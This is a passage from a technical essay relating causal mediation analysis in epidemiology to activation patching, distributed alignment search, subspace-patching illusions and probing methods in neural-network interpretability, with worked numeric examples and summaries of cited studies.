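Aspirin could account for none of the effect, all of it, or half. A trial that randomised both the drug and the aspirin would give the same results in all three cases. If we assume cross-world independence, the answer is half. Without that assumption, the data still limit the answer to a range, here 0 to 50 points.

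### A common cause that the treatment changes

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) discusses a hypothetical study of knee replacement. Surgery improves older patients' quality of life, perhaps partly by increasing their walking speed, which is the mediator.

Suppose that knee pain slows walking and also lowers quality of life directly. Surgery, the treatment, changes a patient's pain, which is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. With L for pain, walking speed M(a') depends on L(a'), and quality of life Y(a,m) depends on L(a). L(a') and L(a) are the same person's pain under two treatments, and they are usually related because someone who is sensitive to pain without surgery is probably sensitive to it with surgery. M(a') and Y(a,m) are then related too, which violates cross-world independence.

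Pain is therefore a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AIDS example. Even with everyone's pain recorded, natural effects are identifiable only under further assumptions. One such assumption is that surgery leaves patients in the same order from least to most pain, so that a patient's pain without surgery determines their pain with it.

Andrews and Didelez also show that ruling out such common causes is not enough. They imagine a gene that damages natural knee joints and so slows walking. Surgery removes this effect by replacing the joint, but the gene also worsens scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life without affecting walking. The gene therefore affects only quality of life in patients who have surgery, and only walking speed in those who don't. Neither group contains a hidden common cause, yet M(a') and Y(a,m) both depend on the gene.

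They simulated this situation with 327,680 combinations of plausible settings. In one of the worst cases with a yes-or-no outcome, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the standard formula gave −0.017, less than a third of its size. Without assuming cross-world independence, the data allowed any value from −0.424 to 0.566, so even the sign of the effect could not be determined.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a pair of river-blindness studies with the same structure, and notes that even a trial that randomised both the treatment and the mediator would not reveal a problem. Robins and Greenland had already explained that a proper check would require a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which each person receives one treatment, returns completely to their earlier condition, and then receives the other. This is impossible with a knee replacement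 because the surgery cannot be fully reversed.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Epidemiologists have found two main ways to avoid the assumption, both of which change the question. Interventional effects, which VanderWeele and colleagues defined in their usual form in 2014 and Vansteelandt and Daniel took up in 2017, give up on each person's own mediator value. Let G(a') be a value drawn at random from the values that people with similar characteristics would have under treatment a'. The interventional indirect effect is the average of

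Y(a,G(a)) − Y(a,G(a'))

A trial could in principle carry out both halves of this comparison. The effect is also identifiable when treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as long as researchers measure that cause.

In the aspirin example, G(a') gives aspirin to a random half of the patients. The recovery rate is then 25% and the interventional indirect effect is 25 points, regardless of which patients would have taken aspirin without the drug. If the patients whom aspirin helps would take it with or without the drug, then the drug changes aspirin intake only among patients whom aspirin doesn't help. The drug therefore helps nobody by changing their intake, but the interventional indirect effect is still half the total effect.

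Miles proves that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual has a mediated effect, and argues that a measure of mediation should be zero in that case. Defenders reply that such cases are extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from the people whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that the effect can have the wrong sign even when these groups overlap. Interventional direct and indirect effects also may not add up to the ordinary total effect.

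Resample ablation involves a similar substitution. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing activations with their values from a different input. Suppose each clean prompt and its corrupted partner differ only in a sign, as in (9 − 2) × 3 and (9 + 2) × 3, and a certain head carries only the first number. Noising the head with its state from the partner prompt changes nothing, because the first number is 9 in both. Using its state from a random corrupted prompt, such as (5 + 1) × 4, inserts a 5 and probably makes the answer wrong. Resample ablation would therefore show a large effect for a head that does not carry the sign.

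Resample ablation is in one respect further from mediation than an interventional effect is, because it usually compares one random draw with the intact run instead of comparing two random draws. To obtain the interventional effect, a researcher would also replace the head's state with one from a random clean prompt. If the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same mix of first numbers, the two replacements do equal damage on average and the interventional effect is zero. Comparing one draw with the intact run instead measures how much the model relies on the head having the right value. Causal scrubbing, a related method, restricts some of the draws to inputs that give a chosen variable the same value, much as epidemiologists draw from people with similar characteristics.

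### Splitting the treatment

The alternative is to split the treatment into parts that act along different routes. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* illustrates these separable effects with a trial of a programme that gets people to stop smoking. Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure along with a smoker's exposure to everything else. With n for nicotine and o for the other toxins,

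Y(smoking, M(not smoking)) = Y(n = 0, o = 1)

The left side combines two incompatible treatments of one person, while the right side describes a product that a company could make. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, the existing trial is enough to predict the result, even though everyone in it had either both components or neither. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale, a new trial can check the prediction. The approach doesn't require setting anyone's blood pressure, but it does require a treatment whose parts act separately.

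The statistician Qingyuan Zhao objects to making this a general requirement in *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, the source of the earlier drug-search example. In that example, a single mutation causes the disease. Nobody can split the mutation into parts, yet the mediation analysis still leads the scientists to the right protein. Zhao's explanation is that they have in mind an intervention on the link between the mutation and the protein, not on either variable. Zhao still values separable effects because they give researchers a story they can test, and criticises statisticians who treat identification as complete once they have proved a formula.

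In a network, a researcher can both split any "treatment" and intervene on any link, because path patching gives each route its own copy of the input.

### What rerunning a network solves

Activation patching is like a crossover trial without carryover, which would be impossible with a knee patient. The weights are the same in every run, and only the saved state persists between runs. Noising therefore directly gives Y(a,M(a')), the output on input a when the mediator is set to its value on input a', with no assumption about hidden common causes.

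This still holds when earlier components both feed the patched head and affect the output by other routes. Such common causes would generally make the natural effects unidentifiable in a clinical study, but in a network they complicate only the interpretation of a score. Miles notes that indirect effects for individual people are never identifiable, whereas patching measures one for every pair of prompts. The remaining uncertainty at this level is how far an average over the chosen prompts applies to other prompts.

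Joshi, Mueller and colleagues are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They use the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Observations show whether two things occur together, interventions show what happens on average when someone changes one of them, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. They classify activation patching as an intervention and leave open when it amounts to a counterfactual in a transformer.

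Activation patching seems to identify the effect of one component on one prompt whenever the computation is deterministic. Counterfactuals about people are hard because unobserved conditions may differ between the actual case and the imagined one. No unobserved conditions differ when a researcher repeats a run exactly except for one state.

The caution is better justified for larger claims. Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and reports finding "the mechanism" for it. The experiment does not rule out that another set of components could do the same, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small can.

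### From a component to a named variable

A patching experiment changes a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers. Saying that the patch changed the subtotal from 13 to 7 adds a claim that the patching result doesn't establish.

Epidemiologists have a well-known argument about a similar step. In *Does water kill?* (2016), Miguel Hernán argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which affect lifespan differently. Until someone specifies the intervention, "the outcome if this person were not obese" has no single value.

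The notation Y(a,m) takes for granted that it does have one. Epidemiologists call the relevant condition consistency: a person who has mediator value m in the ordinary course of things has the same outcome as if someone had set the mediator to m. For an activation this is trivially true, because the value is an exact vector and there is only one way to have it. But many different vectors could count as "subtotal 7". Let c(s) be the subtotal that a researcher assigns to state s. The effect of setting the subtotal to 7 in a run on input x is well defined only if

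Y(x,s) = Y(x,s') whenever c(s) = c(s') = 7

We can patch the same site in the target (8 + 5) × 6 from two sources, (9 − 2) × 3 and (3 + 4) × 5, which both have the subtotal 7.

| What the state carries | Output from the first source | Output from the second source |
|---|---|---|
| The subtotal alone | 7 × 6 = 42 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| The subtotal and the multiplier | 7 × 3 = 21 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| The first number | (9 + 5) × 6 = 84 | (3 + 5) × 6 = 48 |

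"Setting the subtotal to 7" has a single effect only in the first row. In the second row, the patch changed both the subtotal and the multiplier, just as weight-loss surgery changes more than a patient's weight. The researcher measured both effects in that row exactly, but neither is the effect of the subtotal.

A different choice of variables might also describe the model better. A network could compute (9 − 2) × 3 as 27 − 6 instead of subtracting first. If the causal diagram has a variable for the subtotal 7 but none for 27 or 6, a search based on it won't look for those two values. Causal inference can test the relations between variables that a researcher proposes, but it doesn't determine which variables to propose. Finer interventions don't determine this either, since a researcher who patches a single neuron still has to say what it represents.

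*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* rejects the demand for a specified intervention. In structural causal models, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Sex, for example, is a cause of height. This argument has some force for networks, because a model might well respond to a subtotal that nobody yet knows how to change cleanly. But to test whether it does, a researcher still has to specify which states correspond to which subtotal.

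Joshi and colleagues describe the remaining uncertainty as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from those data which of them a state represents. New prompts that vary one without the other can shrink the class.

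The wording of research papers often hides this uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, for instance when a paper describes a patching result as what a component "encodes". They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, and their ratings depend on how they interpreted common verbs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited 10 papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Two people who coded 30 papers also found none. Lin and Liu object that papers use good scores on measures such as faithfulness to support causal claims without stating what would make those scores decisive. They ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

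### When any algorithm fits any network

When a state encodes several variables, causal abstraction offers a systematic way to try to separate them before patching. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables, such as a subtotal, and look for a mapping from the network's states to those variables under which intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

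Distributed alignment search trains a reversible function φ that rewrites a state in new coordinates, some of which stand for the subtotal. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two runs, converts the result back with the inverse of φ, and lets the model continue. Training adjusts φ until the outputs match what the algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the outputs match on test examples.

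Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if φ can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every hidden state still determines which input produced it.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
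- The network gives the right answers.

Any algorithm for the task then fits the network perfectly. Roughly, this is because the hidden state still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough φ can compute the algorithm's output after the swap and return a state that makes the network produce it. The computation the researcher hoped to find in the network takes place in φ.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a danger in practice. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, linear versions of φ matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With a non-linear φ, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the linear results no longer seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results.

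The researchers also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. A non-linear φ reached 100% accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex φ matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear functions matched it almost perfectly only after training was complete.

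The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Training failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, with no version of φ doing better than about 50%. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language task, accuracy on the new names was low.

Ordinary patching avoids the theorem's problem because it copies a vector unchanged and trains no function. But it also copies everything else in the vector along with the variable being studied. Restricting φ to linear functions is a compromise, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues find this assumption plausible for their language task but admit they cannot justify it formally.

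### The reply from causal abstraction

Philosophers encountered this problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to these "triviality arguments" by asking which mappings are admissible rather than abandoning the approach. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides to an answer.

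The low accuracy on new names suggests that φ has only memorised how to produce the right outputs for the names it was fitted on. A mapping that captured how the model represents the sentence should work on new names too. Likewise, anyone who claims to have found the subtotal should be able to fit the mapping on one set of numbers and, without changing it, predict the results of patches on another.

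But generalisation cannot settle every case, as another example from Geiger and colleagues makes clear. A circuit receives four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. Here are two ways to build it:

- B1 and B2 hold the results of the two checks, and the output compares them.
- D1 holds the result of the first check, D2 already holds the final answer, and the output copies D2.

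The second design contains the situation that produces answer transfer, but a reversible mapping turns either design into the other. B1 is the same as D1, and B2 is 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, for example, both checks fail, so B1 and B2 are 0 and the answer is 1. In the second design, D1 is 0 and D2 is 1. These are unequal, so the mapping gives 0 for B2, as it should. The mapping works for all 16 possible inputs, so testing more inputs cannot disprove it.

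Patching the physical parts distinguishes the designs. Overwriting B1 with the opposite value changes the output, while overwriting D1 has no effect because the output depends only on D2. The second design can be described as if it contained B1 and B2 only if a simultaneous change to D1 and D2 counts as an intervention on B1 alone. A linear φ could not make this conversion, since checking whether two binary values are equal is not a linear operation. Whether the last step compares two intermediate values or copies a finished answer therefore depends on which changes count as changes to a single variable. A researcher has to decide this before the patching results can answer the question.

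## Patches that work by a route the model does not normally use

A successful patch can move an answer that the source run had already computed, or it can supply an input that the target run's own mechanism then uses. It can also create a signal that the unpatched model never uses, so that the output changes as predicted even though the patched part plays no such role in the model's ordinary behaviour. Backup heads are a different case, because the model does use them when other heads fail.

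The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of a state. The patched vector then mixes values from two runs, and that mixture may not occur in any normal run, whereas a vector copied whole is one that the model produced in the source run.

### Patching along one direction

Researchers patch part of a state because a single vector usually holds several kinds of information. In subspace patching, they replace only the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions. For one direction, represented by a vector v of length 1, the patched state is

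h_patched = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

The dot product v · h measures how far the state h extends along v. The formula replaces the target state's value along v with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, with v = (0, 1), it replaces the second number of a two-number state and keeps the first.

Distributed alignment search, the trained change of coordinates from the previous section, can learn v because its training objective rewards a direction for its effect on the output, whether or not the unpatched model uses that direction.

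### Combining an unused part with a constant part

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong. A patch along v works only if the source and target states differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction that the model uses has both properties, but v can also take each property from a different place:

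v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction varies with the feature under study, but no later part of the model uses it. The dormant direction can affect the output, but its value hardly varies across normal prompts.

Suppose a component's state is two numbers, and the component adds three times the second to the logit difference. The state is (4, 1) in the source run and (0, 1) in the target run. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant.

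| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Amount added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | 3 |
| The first number | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The second number | (0, 1) | 3 |
| The whole state | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 3) | 9 |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | (2, −1) | −3 |

The source state's projection onto (1, 1)/√2 is 5/√2, and the target state's is 1/√2. The patch therefore adds 4/√2 times this direction, which is (2, 2). The second number rises to 3, a value it never normally takes, and the logit difference rises by 6. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the component passes the feature on to the output.

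The last row shows an equal and opposite effect, so we could also describe the component as containing two signals that always cancel, and the patch as separating them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but consider it unlikely in real models, where strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

### Tests on names and facts

Many directions in an MLP's hidden activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, the hidden activations have 3,072 dimensions, and the MLP's last matrix reduces them to 768. The disconnected directions make up that matrix's null space, which therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions at right angles to the null space make up the matrix's row space.

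Makelov and colleagues returned to the indirect object task, where S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction for this signal in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. The original study of the circuit had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP.

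The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, followed by the share of answers that switched. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8%, 0% switched | 123.6%, 54.8% switched |
| Learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% switched | 140.7%, 74.8% switched |
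| Its row-space part | 13.5%, 0.2% switched | 127.5%, 63.1% switched |
| Its null-space part | 0%, 0% switched | 13.9%, 0.4% switched |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, which has no effect by itself. The test prompts used different names and templates from the training prompts, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the result. The most telling evidence is that the researchers still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that the trained layer has learned anything about them.

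The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so the row-space test used the directions that determine where the three name movers attend. The direction that most strongly shifts their attention between the two names had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as expected from the known circuit.

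Makelov and colleagues propose these comparisons as checks. They suggest patching the row-space part alone, patching the whole component, and comparing how much normal prompts vary along the disconnected and dormant parts. They also recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and finding out which components write to and read from a direction. They expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Such an MLP meets both conditions for a misleading direction even if it does nothing for the task. Its hidden activations vary with the feature, which it receives from the residual stream, and its last matrix can write to the direction that the later component reads.

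In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would replace one answer with the other, such as "Paris" with "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions changed the answers, but patching along only their row-space parts or patching the whole MLP had little effect. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction and about 0.4 with the row-space part. Most of the variation that the patch used therefore does not normally affect the MLP's output.

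### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. The developers of distributed alignment search object to that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Geiger is also an author of the conference version of Makelov's paper.

Part of the dispute concerns a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is x. Suppose x is 5 in the source run and 1 in the target run. Patching the third number, which normally determines the output, changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, but by raising the second number, which is 0 for every input, to 2.

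Wu and colleagues apply the row-space test to the direction everyone accepts as correct, (0, 0, 1). Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. They argue that even the correct explanation is therefore an illusion by this test.

The 80% loss occurs only because the row-space part is shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, which gives 5, with no loss. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the supposed illusion stronger, but the patching formula gives the opposite result. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. This network's output depends on only one direction of the state, so both row-space parts become the same vector once rescaled, and the test cannot distinguish the two directions in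 this network.

The reply's more general point still holds. Earlier layers need not write only what later layers read, so a direction that the model does use can have a large null-space part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the tiny network's coordinates can swap the roles of its two directions. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and they regard the boundaries between components as meaningful.

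Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to count as a discovery. The patch switched 4.2% of answers, while their own studies routinely find much higher rates, such as about 85% in a reasoning task. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the use of logit difference by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect this large would together switch the answer.

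Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both sides agree on this, and it supports the original warning. If the MLP does not normally supply the signal, the patch must have created the 46.7% effect.

The reply is most persuasive about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the search only had to find a direction that returned the source's answer. That direction might not work for any other fact, and Wu and colleagues would never recommend such a design. Their objection is a good defence of distributed alignment search when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones. It also describes answer transfer by a learned route, in which the patch produces "Rome" without showing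 that the layer stores or retrieves the fact.

The original paper shows that patching a direction can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The reply shows that a direction can have a null-space part and still be one the model normally uses. The remaining disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", which is reasonable for someone studying what a model can be made to do but would be wrong as an account of what the model does with ordinary prompts.

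### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching the MLP direction had a larger effect than patching the entire MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this is common and trace it largely to the training objective. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the two-number example, the effects of 6 and −6 add up to 0. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest of the state moves the output the opposite way.

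Distributed alignment search usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which rewards a larger effect until the desired answer is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the method's effect at 18,221 sites in six small language models, and it significantly exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the whole-state effect.

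At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the same layer. The median effect of these directions was small, at 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Preventing later attention patterns from responding to the patch removed 75% of the directions' combined effect. Many of the directions apparently worked by making later heads attend to positions they would otherwise have largely ignored.

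Whole-state patching is a useful reference, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-number network, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that passed every check still had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison cannot show whether a particular effect is an illusion.

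Another option is to choose directions by a criterion other than their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts of a state that vary as independently of each other as possible, and argues that this makes misleading combinations less likely.

### States outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader version of the problem. An intervention can produce a divergent state, one outside the range that the model normally produces. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods,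 including distributed alignment search, produced divergent states in practice.

A patched activation can differ harmlessly from the activations a model normally produces. If a change d lies in the null space of a matrix W, then W(h + d) = Wh, so the change has no effect on anything computed from the matrix's output. A later layer might also use only the sign of a number, so that replacing 3 with 1 creates an unfamiliar combination of values but leaves the behaviour the same. Whether the difference matters depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that preserves a layer's output can still alter the steps inside the layer, which would invalidate a claim about those steps.

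A small worked example shows how divergence can mislead. Three units read a four-number state, and a unit is silent whenever its formula gives a negative value:

- u1 = 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5
- u2 = h2 − 0.5
- u3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network chooses class A if the units' total is positive. Its normal A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only u1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only u2. The normal B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the units. A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the average difference between the classes, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The units' total is then 0.5, the same as for a normal A state, but it comes entirely from u3, which none of the four normal states activates.

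The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. The altered state produces A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75, but normal states never produce C when the value is below 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Researchers have started to check how far patched states diverge from normal ones, but distance alone is hard to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched states that lie far from the normal distribution and labels them harmful if they also have at least 10% of the original effect. This rule will catch some hidden routes, but it would also mislabel an unusual state that works through the normal route. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its patches with similar patches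 at the next token. Both moved the states about equally far from normal, but only the patches at the position under study strongly affected the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a hidden route specific to that position remains possible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases with known ground truth that researchers can use to score detectors.

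Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence during training. When a patched state should combine one variable's value from the source with another's from the target, they average normal states that have this combination and penalise the search for producing a patched state far from that average. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty that covered only the relevant directions cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that the search had not seen.

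A smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Patching along one direction never moves a state further than copying the whole source state would, so even a modest change can activate a route that the model does not normally use.

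## Testing whether an intermediate value was computed and used

Suppose a model answers (9 − 2) × 3 without writing any working, and a researcher suspects that it formed the subtotal 7 along the way. The researcher could make four different claims about a particular internal state:

1. The subtotal is readable, meaning that some procedure can recover 7 from the state.
2. The state holds more than copies of the inputs. It combines 9 and 2 in some way instead of storing them side by side.
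3. The combination follows the operation. The state favours the difference when the prompt has a minus sign and the sum when it has a plus sign.
4. The model uses the subtotal, so changing 7 to another number in that state changes the answer to match.

The claim that a model computed an intermediate value and the claim that it used that value need separate evidence. Much of the research on this question uses arithmetic because the rules of language and vision tasks are rarely precise enough to define a candidate internal algorithm (Darade and Thorat, 2026, *Represented Is Not Computed*).

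### Reading a value with a probe

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by a weight matrix and picks the label with the highest score. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered sentence structure, facts, and the correct answers to questions that a model gets wrong.

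A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. The probe may also have detected something other than the intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a hypothetical probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising particular words.

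A failed probe is equally inconclusive. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that a representation can affect a model's behaviour even if the probe under test cannot decode it. Shalev Merin measured how misleading a failure can be by probing for the last digit of a number in a school word problem, which guessing would get right 10% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, a standard probe read the digit correctly in only 12–27% of cases across four models. In the two larger models, training on about 45,000 questions raised the best result to 31% and 52%.

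The state contained the digit, but the standard probe missed it because changing one digit moves the state far less than changing the whole question does. To show that the digit was present, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, subtracted the average of their ten states from each one, and trained a probe on what remained. On kinds of question left out of its training, this minimal-pair probe averaged 79–88% in three of the models and scored 92–97% in the fourth. The probe needs all ten variants of a question, so it can test whether a digit is present but cannot decode a new prompt.

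The same method also recovers information that the model doesn't need for the answer. In one of the models, the probe applied at the end of the prompt could still decode a colour and a number from an irrelevant sentence with at least 96% accuracy. A probe that appears to find the subtotal 7 may therefore be decoding 9 and 2 and computing 9 − 2 itself.

### A test for each claim

Suppose a state holds separate copies of two digits, a and b. A linear probe can score each digit and add the scores, so it can tell perfectly whether a + b is at least 10, even if the model never added the digits. To allow for this, Shalev Merin trains the same probe on an artificial state that contains only the digits. The accuracy of that probe is the copy ceiling. The target is usually the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, which a probe cannot easily work out from separate scores because the remainder returns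 to 0 after 4. Accuracy above the copy ceiling on the model's own state shows that the model has combined the digits.

A state could combine the digits without adding them. It could contain a distinct code for every pair, and a probe could read the sum, the difference or any other function of the pair from that code. The operation swap tests for this with matched problems that differ only in a phrase, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". If the model performs the operation each problem requires, the state should favour the sum in the first version and the difference in the second.

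The first version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed its positive control (a case where the test should succeed). Shalev Merin applied it to Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote down an intermediate value, when the model must already have computed it, but the test did not detect the operation. The probe could decode even random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy at that point, so the correct function could not score meaningfully higher.

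The replacement measures how much of the variation in the state each function accounts for, after removing whatever copies of the inputs explain. Let D₊ be the share for a + b minus the share for a − b in the addition problems, and let D₋ be the reverse in the subtraction problems. The test statistic is

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A fixed preference for sums would raise D₊ and lower D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out. The test requires both differences to be positive and I to be at least 30% of the average share for the function the problem needs. Shalev Merin set this threshold using 420 artificial datasets that mixed the digits together without adding or subtracting them, in which the ratio never exceeded 19%.

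The new version passed on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, neither of which had been used in this way to design it. Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model that solved too few of the problems to serve as a control. Later tests showed two limitations. The result was unclear three tokens before the model wrote the value, so an unclear result is weak evidence that a value is absent. The test also passed in small transformers trained for the purpose, at positions where the value was present but unused. A pass can therefore support the claim that a state follows the operation, but not that the model uses that state.

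To test whether the model uses a candidate value, Shalev Merin clamps it by applying the subspace patch from the previous section along all the directions associated with that value. The directions for a subtotal may overlap with those for a copied digit, so the copied digit's directions need to be removed first. In one arithmetic task, a clamp that included the overlap changed the model's written intermediate value in 30% of pairs. Removing the copied digit's directions reduced this to 2%, so most of the original effect had come from changing an input.

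Removing too much creates the opposite error, in which the test misses a value that the model uses. In five small transformers known to use an intermediate value, one version of the clamp removed the directions of both operands and kept only 26–44% of the value's own directions. It detected the value in three of the five models. In another, it classified the value as unused, although a clamp without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

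### A country that the model never writes

The clearest result comes from the two-step prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To complete it, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the city's country and then that country's capital, without writing the country's name. Shalev Merin tested 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model could place every city correctly.

The researcher swapped states at layers 8, 12 and 16 between prompts about cities in different countries and checked whether the answer became the other country's capital. For example, replacing the state for Lyon with the state for Osaka should change "Paris" to "Tokyo".

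| | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the country | 94–96% from layer 8 | 92–100% from layer 12 |
| Answer changes after replacing the whole state | 85% | 0% |
| After replacing the country's directions, without the copy of the city's name | 79% | 0% |
| After replacing the directions of that copy | 0% | 0% |
| After replacing random directions | 0% | 0% |

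The country is equally readable at both tokens, so a probe would not have distinguished them. But in these layers the model uses the country only at the city's token, where the clamp's advantage over a random subspace is 0.79.

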